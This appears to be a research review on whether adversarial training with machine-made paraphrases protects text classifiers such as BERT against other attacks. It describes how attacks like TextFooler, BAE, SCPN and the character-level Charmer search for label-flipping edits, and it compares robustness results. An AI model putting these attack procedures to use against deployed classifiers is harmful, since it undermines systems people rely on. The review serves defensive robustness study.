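# Whether adversarial training on paraphrases protects text classifiers against other kinds of attack

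## Attack types, paraphrase generators and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a topic for a news story. Small changes of wording can make it switch its label even though a human reader would still choose the original one. An altered text that causes such a switch is an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one is an attack. One defence, adversarial training on paraphrases, adds machine-made rewordings of the training texts to the training data. Few experiments directly measure how far that protection extends beyond the kind of rewording used in training, and the question remains open.

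The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences (SST-2 in its two-label version), contains the line "it's a charming and often affecting journey". A paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence, as in "the journey is charming, and it often moves you". A word substitution keeps the structure but replaces a word, as in "it's a charming and often affecting voyage". A character edit changes characters within a word, as in "it's a %harming and often affecting journey". This last example is a real attack output from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), and it changed a classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

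### How the three attack types work

A sentence-paraphrase attack needs almost no search. A generator writes a fixed number of rewordings, the attacker runs the classifier on each, and any rewording that flips the label counts as a success. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018), the generator receives no signal from the classifier and may change any word and any part of the sentence structure. Only its training and a filter preserve the meaning. The filter discards a rewording if its overlap with the input in short runs of words falls below 0.5, or if its similarity score falls below 0.7. The similarity score compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences so that similar meanings get similar numbers.

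Word-substitution attacks search for replacement words that change the classifier's label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that uses only the label and confidence score the classifier returns. TextFooler ranks words by how far the confidence in the correct label falls when each is deleted, and skips function words such as "the" and "when". Starting with the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms with an embedding similarity above 0.7. It drops any that have a different part of speech or that lower the similarity of the whole sentence to the original below a threshold. If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word.

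Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a pretrained language model that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and its accuracy dropped from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they changed the same share of words but chose them at random, its accuracy was 68.3%. Other attacks of this type differ mainly in how they find candidate words. BAE, for instance, generates words that fit the surrounding context.

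Character-level attacks usually bound the change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. If S_k is the set of all strings within k edits of a sentence, a classifier is k-robust at that sentence when it gives every string in S_k the same label. Checking every string becomes impractical as k grows, because the size of S_k grows exponentially. With an alphabet of n characters, S_k holds at least (n^(k+1) − 1)/(n − 1) strings, which is 27,931 for 30 characters and three edits. This lower bound counts only the strings made by adding up to k characters to the front of the sentence.

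Charmer, a character-level attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, searches greedily for edits. It considers every character and every gap between characters, including both ends of the text, so a 46-character sentence has 93 positions. It puts a blank at each position, measures how much this harms the classifier's prediction, and keeps the 20 most damaging positions. It then tries every character in the alphabet at those positions, makes the most damaging edit, and repeats the process, up to a limit of ten edits on short texts. It succeeded every time against BERT on SST-2, with an average of 1.47 edits. Its edits may break grammar and spelling, whereas some earlier character attacks have rules to keep words legible, such as leaving the first and last letters unchanged and not editing words of fewer than four letters.

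*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by the constraints they are supposed to meet. Synonym attacks are meant to preserve meaning and grammar, stay close to the original string, and look unmodified to a reader. Paraphrase attacks don't have to stay close to the original string, and character attacks don't have to preserve grammar.

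Attacks do not always honour these constraints. For the "charming" sentence, TextFooler produced "it 's a cutie and often afflicts journey", and BAE produced "it 's a dark and often winding journey". Both count as successes because the prediction turned negative, although negative is a defensible reading of the second. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether TextFooler's sentences were similar to the originals and got an average of 0.91 out of 1 on film reviews. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". They argue that people call two sentences similar when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimates that 96% to 99% of the adversarial examples from four attacks on BERT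 fail to preserve meaning.

The thresholds used in an attack greatly affect its success rate. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's word-similarity threshold to 0.9 and its sentence threshold to 0.98 (with a different sentence encoder) and added a grammar checker, but did not change the search. Judges then agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning, and the attack's success rate on film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. A robustness figure for word substitution therefore depends as much on the attack's settings as on the classifier, and two figures are comparable only if the settings match.

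### Back-translation and SCPN

Back-translation paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. Iyyer and colleagues translated from English to Czech and back, and took the ten most probable outputs for each sentence. The changes are mostly to words, such as "frailty" becoming "weakness" or "every nanosecond" becoming "each nanosecond", while the structure tends to stay the same. They measured this by comparing parse templates. A parse is a tree that groups the words of a sentence into phrases, and the template is its top two levels. For "She drove home.", the template records little more than a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The template exactly matched the input's in 28.7% of the back-translated sentences, which is a strict test because a single differing constituent counts as a mismatch.

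The syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) lets the user choose the syntactic structure of the paraphrase. Its training data also came from back-translation and began as more than 50 million English sentence pairs, each made up of a reference sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart. Iyyer and colleagues parsed the pairs and trained a neural network to produce one sentence of a pair from the other sentence and the target sentence's parse.

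A full parse is awkward to write by hand, so the user supplies only a sentence and a template, and generation runs in two stages. First, a separate network called the parse generator predicts a complete parse tree from the template and the sentence's own parse. SCPN then writes the new sentence word by word, using the input sentence and the relevant part of the predicted tree at each step. Given "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" and a template that opens with a prepositional phrase, it wrote "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A pretrained sentiment classifier classified the original correctly but misclassified the paraphrase.

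For their attacks, Iyyer and colleagues sampled ten templates at random from the twenty most frequent in the training corpus. An unsuitable template can ruin the sentence: "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" became "look at the time the thief comes". Even when the parse generator follows the requested template, the finished sentence may not. The generator's trees match the template 99.9% of the time, but only 51.6% of the finished sentences do.

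The two generators produce paraphrases of about the same quality. Crowdworkers judged 100 pairs from each and rated 62.3% of SCPN's outputs and 65.0% of the back-translations as grammatical paraphrases. They rated 18.3% and 17.7%, respectively, as not paraphrases at all. Both generators also derive from the same Czech–English translation system. If training on one protects a classifier against the other, that is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness than protection against an unrelated paraphraser would be.

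### Broken rate and attack success rate

The simplest form of adversarial training is to make altered copies of the training texts, give each copy the label of its original, and train the classifier on both. Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler examples that had fooled BERT. A more demanding form makes new altered texts throughout training to fool the current classifier. Paraphrase training can use rewordings picked at random or picked because they fool the classifier. Iyyer and colleagues used random templates and found that SCPN broke fewer examples after this training.

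An example is "broken" if the classifier labels the original correctly but at least one of the tested paraphrases flips the prediction. The broken rate is the share of correctly classified examples that are broken, and it depends on how many paraphrases are tested. If each paraphrase independently flips the label with probability 5%, the broken rate is 1 − 0.95^10, about 40%, with ten paraphrases and 1 − 0.95^5, about 23%, with five. A defence that halves the flip probability to 2.5% gives a broken rate of about 22% with ten paraphrases, so testing half as many paraphrases lowers the broken rate almost as much as halving the classifier's weakness.

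Real paraphrases of one sentence are not independent, since they share words and a borderline sentence breaks easily under any of them. If either all ten or none flipped the prediction, the broken rate would stay at 5%. Iyyer and colleagues gave both generators ten tries, but the comparison can still be unfair if a filter rejects more outputs from one generator than from the other, leaving unequal numbers of paraphrases.

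Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that an attack flips. Many papers instead report the accuracy that remains after the attack, which can be converted to a success rate by dividing the loss in accuracy by the original accuracy. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, a loss of 74.5 points, so the success rate was 86.6%. A broken rate is the same kind of fraction, but it comes from a short fixed list of candidates, whereas TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries to the classifier per short review and 1,134 per long one. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) also uses the query count as a measure of robustness, since a model is harder to compromise if an attacker needs more queries.

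### Replayed and adaptive attacks

Researchers can test a defended classifier on adversarial examples found earlier against another classifier, or run the attack afresh against the defended one. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) calls the first static evaluation and the second targeted evaluation, and attributes some conflicting conclusions in the literature to authors not stating which they had used. The two are usually called replayed and adaptive attacks.

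Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, built a replayed test set by attacking three classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, until each attack had succeeded 800 times per classifier and dataset. They then kept the original texts whose altered versions had fooled all three. For BAE on a set of encyclopedia entries, this left 347 originals. The test set takes little compute to reuse and is the same for every model under test, but its examples exploit the weaknesses of the three classifiers originally attacked.

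Replay, which tests a model on adversarial examples built against another model, tends to overstate robustness. In *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023), TextFooler examples that by construction fooled the original model 100% of the time fooled the defended one only 33.48% of the time. The defence may not account for all of that drop, because an undefended classifier can also resist examples built against a different model. Jin and colleagues found that BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the long film reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, close to its ordinary accuracy. A fresh TextFooler attack on the same kind of BERT classifier cut its accuracy to 13.6%. Examples transfer better on sentence-pair tasks, so the overstatement varies by task.

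Even adaptive tests can mislead if they rest on one training run. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT again after adversarial training and found that its accuracy under attack on film reviews had risen from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and found no significant change. They suggested that the earlier gain may have come from a single lucky model, because the results varied so much between seeds.

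### The train-by-test table

Transfer is a gain in robustness, relative to an undefended baseline, against an attack not used in training. Testing for it requires a grid with training attacks as rows and test attacks as columns.

| Training data | SCPN paraphrases | Back-translations | Word substitutions | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only (undefended) | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
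| Plus SCPN paraphrases | Protection against the training generator | Transfer to another generator | Transfer to another attack type | Transfer to another attack type |
| Plus back-translations | Transfer to another generator | Protection against the training generator | Transfer to another attack type | Transfer to another attack type |
| Plus word substitutions | Transfer to another attack type | Transfer to another attack type | Protection against the training attack type | Transfer to another attack type |
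| Plus character edits | Transfer to another attack type | Transfer to another attack type | Transfer to another attack type | Protection against the training attack type |

Each cell gives a broken rate or an attack success rate, which is informative mainly through its difference from the rate for the undefended classifier in the same column. Comparing cells along a row is not very informative, because the attacks differ in search effort and constraints.

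Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one set of BERT models on SST-2 with Charmer's character edits and another with the word-level attack TextGrad, then tested each set against new attacks of both types. Their comparison did not include paraphrases.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Success of character attack | Success of word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
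| Character edits (Charmer) | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| Word substitutions (TextGrad) | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

The character attack in this grid is limited to one edit, so it succeeds on 64% of the undefended model's predictions, compared with 100% for the full version. Training on character edits cut the 64% figure by more than two thirds but did not change the success rate of the word attack. Training on TextGrad, a word-level attack, also helped against TextFooler, a different attack that substitutes words. The TextGrad models did slightly worse than the undefended model against character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues interpret this as harm, but the difference is 3.3 points and the spread over five training runs is 4.9, so it is safer to conclude that there was no gain. The undefended row has no spread and appears to come from a single public model, so it is an imperfect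 control.

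## How paraphrases are used in training, and how much of the attack space they reach

In paraphrase training, a generator rewords each training text k times. The paraphrases that pass a similarity filter go into the training data with the original text's label. With k = 4, a dataset of 10,000 sentences grows to 50,000 if every paraphrase passes.

The published studies vary this recipe only slightly. Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased their training sentences with the same templates they used for the attack, and gave each paraphrase the same weight as an original sentence. *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (2021) introduced SynPG, a generator that learns without paraphrase pairs, and added four of its paraphrases per training example. *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* (2022)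 also added four, one for each of four common templates. In *destroR* (2025), Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues trained Bangla sentiment classifiers with one paraphrase per sentence and a minimum similarity of 0.7. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used a language model as the generator, prompting it to rephrase a text while keeping its meaning and tone. Its classifier is a guard model, which estimates the probability that a chatbot's answer is safe.

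A paraphrase should be given the original text's label only if that label is still correct. If it drops a "not" or a keyword that decides the label, it enters the training data with a wrong label. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) call a transformation valid only if every text it can produce has the same true label as its input. They point out that back-translation gives little control over which words are kept. For topic classification, where a few keywords decide the label, they therefore used a method that replaces only uninformative words.

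### Three training objectives

Let x_0 be the original text, y its label, and x_1 to x_k its paraphrases. The loss on a text is ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The simplest objective is the average loss over the original and its sampled paraphrases:

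L_avg = [ℓ(x_0, y) + ℓ(x_1, y) + … + ℓ(x_k, y)] / (k + 1)

Retraining on the enlarged dataset minimises this quantity. It pushes the classifier to be right on typical paraphrases, and one bad failure among many successes costs little. The second objective counts only the worst case:

L_worst = max [ℓ(x_0, y), ℓ(x_1, y), …, ℓ(x_k, y)]

Worst-case training lowers the loss only by improving the classifier on whichever version it currently handles worst. Suppose classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on a sentence and 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on its four paraphrases, while classifier B gives it 0.7 on all five texts. With two possible labels, the last paraphrase breaks A, but none of them breaks B. Average-loss training favours A, whose average loss is 0.30 against 0.36 for B. Worst-case training favours B, whose worst-case loss is 0.36 against 1.20 for A. The broken rate also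 depends on the worst paraphrase in the list, so average-loss training does not directly optimise what the test measures.

The third objective adds a consistency penalty, which compares the classifier's predictions with each other:

L_cons = ℓ(x_0, y) + λ · (1/k) · Σ_j D(p(· | x_0) ‖ p(· | x_j))

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The weight λ sets how heavily to penalize disagreement. The penalty would not work alone, because a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 on every version is consistent but always wrong. The first term, the ordinary loss on labels, penalizes those wrong predictions.

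The penalty needs no labels, so it also works on unlabelled text, which was its original appeal. Xie and colleagues back-translated unlabelled texts through French and set λ to 1 in most of their experiments. They held the prediction on the original fixed while computing each update, so that training moved the prediction on the paraphrase towards it. Their aim was accuracy with few labels, and with 20 labelled reviews they got an error rate of 4.20% on unattacked long film reviews from IMDB. *Few-shot Text Classification with Dual Contrastive Consistency* (2022) uses a similar penalty between a text and its back-translation, and *Guarding the Meaning* uses consistency training to improve robustness.

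### Paraphrases made once and paraphrases chosen afresh

Any of these objectives can use paraphrases from a fixed list or paraphrases chosen during training. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, call these offline and online augmentation. In the offline adversarial version, researchers train a classifier, attack it once on every training text, and train a new classifier on the original texts plus the successful alterations. In the online version, half of each training batch consists of texts altered to fool the current version of the classifier, so the examples change as its weaknesses change.

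Online augmentation, which generates new examples during training, is slow. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) timed BERT training over four passes of IMDB. Ordinary training took 79 minutes, and training with back-translations made beforehand took 211. Three methods that searched for new word substitutions at every step took between 1,494 and 1,601 minutes. They consider back-translation impractical inside the training loop.

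This extra computation helps explain why paraphrase studies mostly use the combination that needs the least. Iyyer and colleagues generated their paraphrases once, without using the classifier, and minimised the average loss. The papers that introduced SynPG and its successor did the same. Ahmed and colleagues suggest sampling several paraphrases and keeping the most damaging one, but leave this for future work. Recent work on large language models goes further towards the worst case. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) fine-tunes a question-answering model on paraphrases that keep the meaning but are hard for the model. In *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), an inner loop learns a damaging change to the model's internal representation of the text, which avoids searching for the worst rewording, and an outer loop trains the model to withstand that change.

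### The counting problem

With word substitution, a sentence of m words with n substitutes for each has (n + 1)^m variants, because every word can also stay as it is. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has 6^20 variants, about 3.7 quadrillion. Checking them at a million per second would take about 116 years. Training on four of these variants would cover about one in every 900 trillion.

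If the attacker may change at most two of the 20 words, the total falls to 4,851 versions, including the original. Whole-sentence paraphrases can't be counted with a formula like this, because no dictionary lists them, but they can combine new words with new structures. A test on language models suggests that a few paraphrases don't exhaust the possibilities. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the models' answers kept getting less consistent as the number of paraphrases of each question rose from one to five. Presenting the paraphrases in reverse order gave nearly the same curve, so the decline did not come from a few bad paraphrases at the end of the list.

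A large number of variants does not prove that sampling fails, because neural networks generalise, and a classifier may handle quadrillions of variants correctly after seeing four. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of whether this happens in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They let an attacker replace every word of an IMDB review at once, each with one of up to eight near neighbours in an embedding space built to keep antonyms apart. The median review had 10^31 variants.

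They trained small networks from before the BERT era in three ways. One set saw only the original reviews, and another also saw four variants of each review, drawn at random from the full set of allowed variants. The last set used interval bound propagation, which handles all variants at once without listing them. For each word, the method draws the smallest box, in embedding space, that contains the word and all its substitutes. It then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take for any input inside the boxes. At the output this gives an upper bound on the loss of the worst variant. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this bound:

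(1 − κ) · ℓ(x, y) + κ · u(x, y)

Here u is the upper bound and κ, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. If the prediction is correct even at the bound, no combination of substitutions can flip the label, and the review counts as certified.

Jia and colleagues attacked the networks with a genetic algorithm that kept a population of 60 altered versions of a review and mutated and recombined them over 40 rounds. On 1,000 test reviews, the convolutional network's accuracy under this attack was 8% after normal training, 35% after data augmentation and 75% after interval bound propagation. The network trained with interval bound propagation had certified robustness on 74.2% of the reviews, so a stronger search could have lowered its accuracy only slightly. The certified figure for the augmented network was 0.3%, but the bounds may be very loose for a network that was not trained on them, so its true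 robustness could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35%.

Jia and colleagues varied the number of random variants per review from 1 to 64, but augmentation never reached high accuracy under attack. Interval training nearly eliminated the errors that required the attack to change many words, while augmentation left many of them. This is because random samples rarely contain the particular combination of 15 changes that an attacker would assemble.

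Sampling did much better on shorter texts. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the attacker could alter only one sentence, the best augmented model reached 70.8% accuracy under attack and the best interval-trained model 75.0%, compared with about 41% after normal training. Interval bound propagation lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%. The technique has not become a standard defence for pretrained language models. Ivgi and Berant explain that the bounds become too loose to be practical after passing through the many layers of a transformer, the architecture behind BERT.

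Jia and colleagues had ruled out searching for adversarial examples at every training step as too slow. Two years later, Ivgi and Berant did this with BERT, using a stricter list of substitutions and changing at most one word in ten. They measured robust accuracy, the share of texts for which neither of two search attacks found a variant the classifier got wrong. Each figure in the table is the average of three runs.

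| Training data | SST-2 robust accuracy | IMDB robust accuracy | IMDB training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 80.5% | 41.2% | 1× |
| Plus 4 random variants per text | 83.6% | 57.0% | 4.5× |
| Plus 12 random variants per text | 84.2% | 60.1% | 11.5× |
| Plus adversarial variants made once | 84.6% | 54.3% | 60× |
| Plus adversarial variants made at every step | 85.3% | 78.9% | 271× |

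Ivgi and Berant estimate that short SST-2 sentences have about 28 variants each, and on these, random sampling came within about a point of the method that used the most computation. On IMDB, where they estimate 2.27 × 10^64 variants, it fell 19 points short. Both estimates appear to ignore the cap of changing one word in ten, but with it the IMDB figure would still exceed 10^35. Length does not fully explain the gap. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs with an estimated 3.64 × 10^25 variants each, the gap was under six points.

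On IMDB, making adversarial examples only once took 13 times as much training computation as adding four random ones and did worse, probably because the adversarial examples target the weaknesses of a classifier that the researchers then replace. The random paraphrases that most studies use for training may therefore be no worse than adversarial ones made in advance. But both methods fell well short of online training, even though training and test used the same kind of change and the same list of substitutes.

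### Learned invariance or the generator's habits

If a classifier learned only the labels of the texts it saw, random paraphrases would give almost no protection against a large attack space. Xie and colleagues illustrate this limiting case with a graph of 15 texts, in which two texts are linked if the augmentation can turn one into the other. Adding paraphrases of labelled texts spreads each label only to direct neighbours, which determines the labels of nine texts. A consistency penalty on unlabelled texts spreads labels along whole chains of links and determines all 15. Real networks seem to do better than this limiting case, because training on random variants helped in the IMDB experiments even though the attacks almost never used a variant from the training data.

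One explanation is that the classifier becomes invariant to features that change while the label stays the same. SCPN paraphrases move clauses around, for example, so the classifier learns to give word order less weight. This would protect it against reorderings it has never seen, including those from other generators. On this account, the number of variants matters less than the number of features that vary. Ahmed and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, concluding that different attacks share structural and lexical changes, so training on one helps against another. But they tested only adversarially trained classifiers, with no undefended baseline, so we cannot tell from their figures how large the gain was.

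A classifier can't be trained to ignore every kind of change, because a change that is harmless in one sentence can decide the label in another. Jia and colleagues considered making their classifier treat all neighbouring words as identical. Linking neighbours of neighbours put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier has to distinguish those words. It can also only partly ignore word order, which affects sentiment, as in "not good, but funny" and "good, but not funny".

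The competing explanation is that the classifier adapts to the generator's style. A generator tends to reuse certain words and constructions, and SCPN, as Iyyer and colleagues used it, draws on only twenty templates. Training on its output may teach a classifier to label text in that style correctly and little else. Iyyer and colleagues caution that their experiment shows robustness only to the templates they used.

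Ivgi and Berant found a small example of such specialisation. They trained an IMDB classifier on a fixed set of TextFooler examples, then attacked it with four search methods that all used the same list of substitutes. Its robust accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.5% against TextFooler and by less than three points against two other searches, but fell from 73.1% to 67.7% against random sampling. Training online with their own best-first search raised robust accuracy against all four attacks by between 14 and 29 points. Even within a single attack type, then, adversarial training can produce either specialised or broader robustness, depending partly on how the examples are chosen.

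The two accounts make different predictions for a classifier trained on SCPN paraphrases:

| Attack on the trained classifier | If it learned to discount word order | If it learned SCPN's habits |
|---|---|---|
| SCPN with the training templates | Gain | Gain |
| SCPN with new templates | Gain | Smaller gain or none |
| An unrelated generator that restructures sentences | Gain | Little or no gain |
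| Back-translation, which mostly changes words | Little gain | Some gain possible, since SCPN learned from back-translated text |
| Word substitution | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Character edits | No gain | No gain |

Paraphrases from the unrelated generator are the best test of which account is right. Failure against character edits would fit both, so it would do little to distinguish them. Training on back-translations allows a second comparison, because it exposes the classifier to changes of vocabulary. If the classifier learns that near-synonyms are interchangeable, it should also resist TextFooler better, but if it learns only the words the translation system tends to use, it should gain little, because TextFooler draws its substitutes from a different list.

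## Robustness to the training generator and to other paraphrase generators

Iyyer and colleagues tested the easiest case, in which the same generator produces the training paraphrases and the attacks. Their classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs, pre-BERT neural networks that read a sentence word by word in both directions. One classified film reviews from SST-2, whose sentences are complicated and vary a lot in structure. The other classified how two sentences relate, for instance whether the first entails the second, using pairs from SICK, whose sentences are nearly all short and simple. On SICK, they paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair.

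They attacked each classifier with SCPN, using ten templates per sentence, and separately with ten back-translations per sentence. Then they added paraphrases from one of the two generators to the training set, retrained the classifier, and attacked it again with the same generator.

| Generator for training and attack | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Broken rate before | Broken rate after |
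|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | SST-2 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| Back-translation | SST-2 | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| SCPN | SICK | 82.1% | 82.7% | 33.8% | 19.8% |
| Back-translation | SICK | 82.1% | 82.0% | 20.4% | 11.2% |

Training on SCPN paraphrases lowered SCPN's broken rate by a quarter on SST-2 and by two fifths on SICK, with almost no loss of accuracy. SCPN still broke nearly a third of the SST-2 sentences, although the classifier had trained on paraphrases from the same generator and templates.

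Training on back-translations nearly halved the broken rate on SICK but had no effect on SST-2. Iyyer and colleagues attribute the failure on SST-2 to back-translation's lack of syntactic variety. But the attack also consisted of back-translations, so the classifier did not need syntactic variety to resist it. Sentence length may matter more. A short SICK sentence has far fewer words to replace than a long film review, so the training paraphrases for SICK may contain most of the replacements in the attack.

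For each dataset, Iyyer and colleagues reported results only for attacks from the same generator that produced the training paraphrases, so the experiment does not measure transfer between generators. They already had the classifiers and paraphrases needed to test the SCPN-trained classifier on back-translations and the back-translation-trained classifier on SCPN paraphrases. They cautioned that the gain holds for the set of templates that SCPN used. They expected a larger set to protect against freer rewordings but did not test this.

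### Paraphrases that change the label

To measure how often the generators had changed the correct label, Iyyer and colleagues randomly sampled 100 adversarial examples per generator and asked three crowdworkers to label each one. On SST-2, the workers' labels matched the original label for 77.1% of SCPN's examples and 68.1% of back-translation's. On SICK, they matched for 77.7% of SCPN's and 81.0% of back-translation's. With samples of this size, the nine-point gap on SST-2 could be due to chance.

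The broken rate counts an invalid paraphrase as a failure even though the classifier may have been right to change its answer. If the sampled examples are typical, about 9.6 of the 41.8 points in SCPN's broken rate on SST-2 came from texts whose label had changed, which leaves about 32% for valid paraphrases. The same correction lowers back-translation's broken rate from 20.2% to about 14%. The correction is rough because a sentence with an invalid paraphrase that flips the prediction may also have a valid one that does.

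In training, the same errors teach the classifier to keep a label that the text no longer supports. Suppose SCPN drops the "not" from "not a good film", and the training data then contains "a good film" with a negative label. After enough such examples, the classifier gives less weight to "good". Its predictions then change less often when a test paraphrase drops a "not", so its broken rate falls, although a reader would call those predictions wrong.

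On SST-2 this could account for a large part of the measured gain. The broken rate fell by 10.4 points after SCPN training, barely more than the 9.6 points that came from invalid paraphrases. Training is unlikely to have fixed the invalid cases first and left the valid ones alone, but the published numbers are consistent with that. On SICK, the broken rate fell by 14 points and invalid paraphrases made up only about 7.5 points of it, so at least some of the gain must have come from valid paraphrases. A second round of labelling after the retraining would have shown how much.

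The 77.1% describes only paraphrases that fooled the classifier, and these are more likely than other paraphrases to have changed the true label. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 paraphrases change the true label and that the classifier switches its answer on 32 of them. If it also switches on 108 of the other 960, then 32 of its 140 flips (23%) are invalid, although only 4% of all the paraphrases are. The training data includes every paraphrase that passes the filter, so it probably has a far smaller share of wrong labels than the adversarial examples do. The steady accuracy on unaltered SST-2 sentences fits this.

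### Training on one generator and attacking with another

Two experiments trained classifiers on paraphrases from one syntactically controlled generator and attacked them with paraphrases from another. The first comes from *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, by Kuan-Hao Huang and Kai-Wei Chang. In their generator, SynPG, one encoder receives a sentence's words without their order, another receives its parse, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the sentence from both. To make a paraphrase, the user supplies a different parse. During training, SynPG randomly drops 40% of the input words so that the decoder learns to supply words of its own.

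SynPG discards the word order of its input, which makes mistakes likely. Given "The dog chased the cat on the street" and a template for a passive sentence, it produced "The dog was chased by the cat on the street". Crowdworkers rated 44.3% of SynPG's outputs as grammatical paraphrases and 23.7% as not paraphrases at all. For back-translations through German, the figures were 63.6% and 14.0%.

In *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations*, Huang and colleagues replaced the unordered words with an abstract meaning representation, a graph that records who does what to whom. Their generator, AMRPG, kept the dog and the cat in their correct roles.

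In both experiments, Huang and his colleagues added four paraphrases per training text and attacked the resulting classifiers with up to five SCPN paraphrases per test text. Besides SST-2, they used MRPC, in which the classifier decides whether two sentences paraphrase each other, and RTE, in which it decides whether one text entails another.

| Experiment | Training data | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 broken | MRPC accuracy | MRPC broken | RTE accuracy | RTE broken |
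|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Original texts only | 91.9% | 46.7% | 84.1% | 52.8% | 63.2% | 58.3% |
| 2021 | Plus SynPG paraphrases | 88.9% | 39.6% | 80.1% | 35.5% | 60.7% | 33.9% |
| 2022 | Original texts only | 92.2% | 38.8% | 83.3% | 52.9% | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| 2022 | Plus SynPG paraphrases | 91.5% | 38.5% | 80.6% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 40.3% |
| 2022 | Plus AMRPG paraphrases | 91.6% | 36.7% | 80.6% | 38.3% | 58.8% | 39.3% |

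On the two sentence-pair tasks, the classifiers gained between 10 and 25 points of robustness against a generator they had not trained on. The two experiments gave different results on SST-2. Training on SynPG paraphrases lowered the broken rate by 7 points in the 2021 experiment, but there was almost no gain in the 2022 experiment (0.3 points).

Different training weights may explain the disagreement. In 2022 Huang and his colleagues gave each original text as much weight as its four paraphrases combined. If the 2021 training weighted every text equally, paraphrases made up four fifths of the training signal. That would fit both the larger gain in robustness and the larger loss of accuracy in 2021, when accuracy on SST-2 fell by 3 points, compared with 0.7 in 2022. Neither table reports variation across training runs, and the undefended SST-2 classifiers already differ by 8 points.

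The large gains on RTE are hard to interpret. RTE has two labels, and the classifiers get about 60% of the texts right, only a little better than guessing. The broken rate in these experiments is the share of examples whose prediction changes, apparently whether or not the original prediction was correct. A classifier that had drifted towards giving every text the same label would change its predictions less often and so look more robust. With AMRPG paraphrases, accuracy on RTE fell by 3.3 points while the broken rate fell by 19.

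Huang and his colleagues attribute AMRPG's advantage over SynPG to the better quality of its paraphrases. The advantage is between one and four points, which could be within the noise. Still, a generator that swaps subjects and objects puts wrong labels into the training data for sentence-pair tasks, where such a swap often changes the correct answer.

### How unfamiliar the SCPN attack was

These results are evidence of transfer only to the extent that SCPN's paraphrases differ from those in the training data. The templates probably overlap, and the texts used to train the generators certainly do.

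The four training templates in the 2022 experiment were a plain statement with a subject and a verb phrase, a bare verb phrase, a noun phrase, and a fragment that opens with a subordinate clause. The attack used the first five templates in SCPN's official script, or the first three on MRPC. OpenAttack, a software library of attacks on text classifiers, includes a version of SCPN with ten default templates, and the first four are the training templates. If the official script lists them in the same order, the attack on MRPC used only structures that the classifier had seen in training, and the attacks on SST-2 and RTE added one new structure, a sentence made of two clauses joined by a conjunction.

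The generators' training data also overlaps. SCPN was trained on the pairs in the back-translation corpus of 50 million sentences, and SynPG and AMRPG were trained on about 20 million of the reference sentences in that corpus, without the machine translations paired with them. All three therefore share a style of source text, much of it from the Czech–English collection used to build the corpus.

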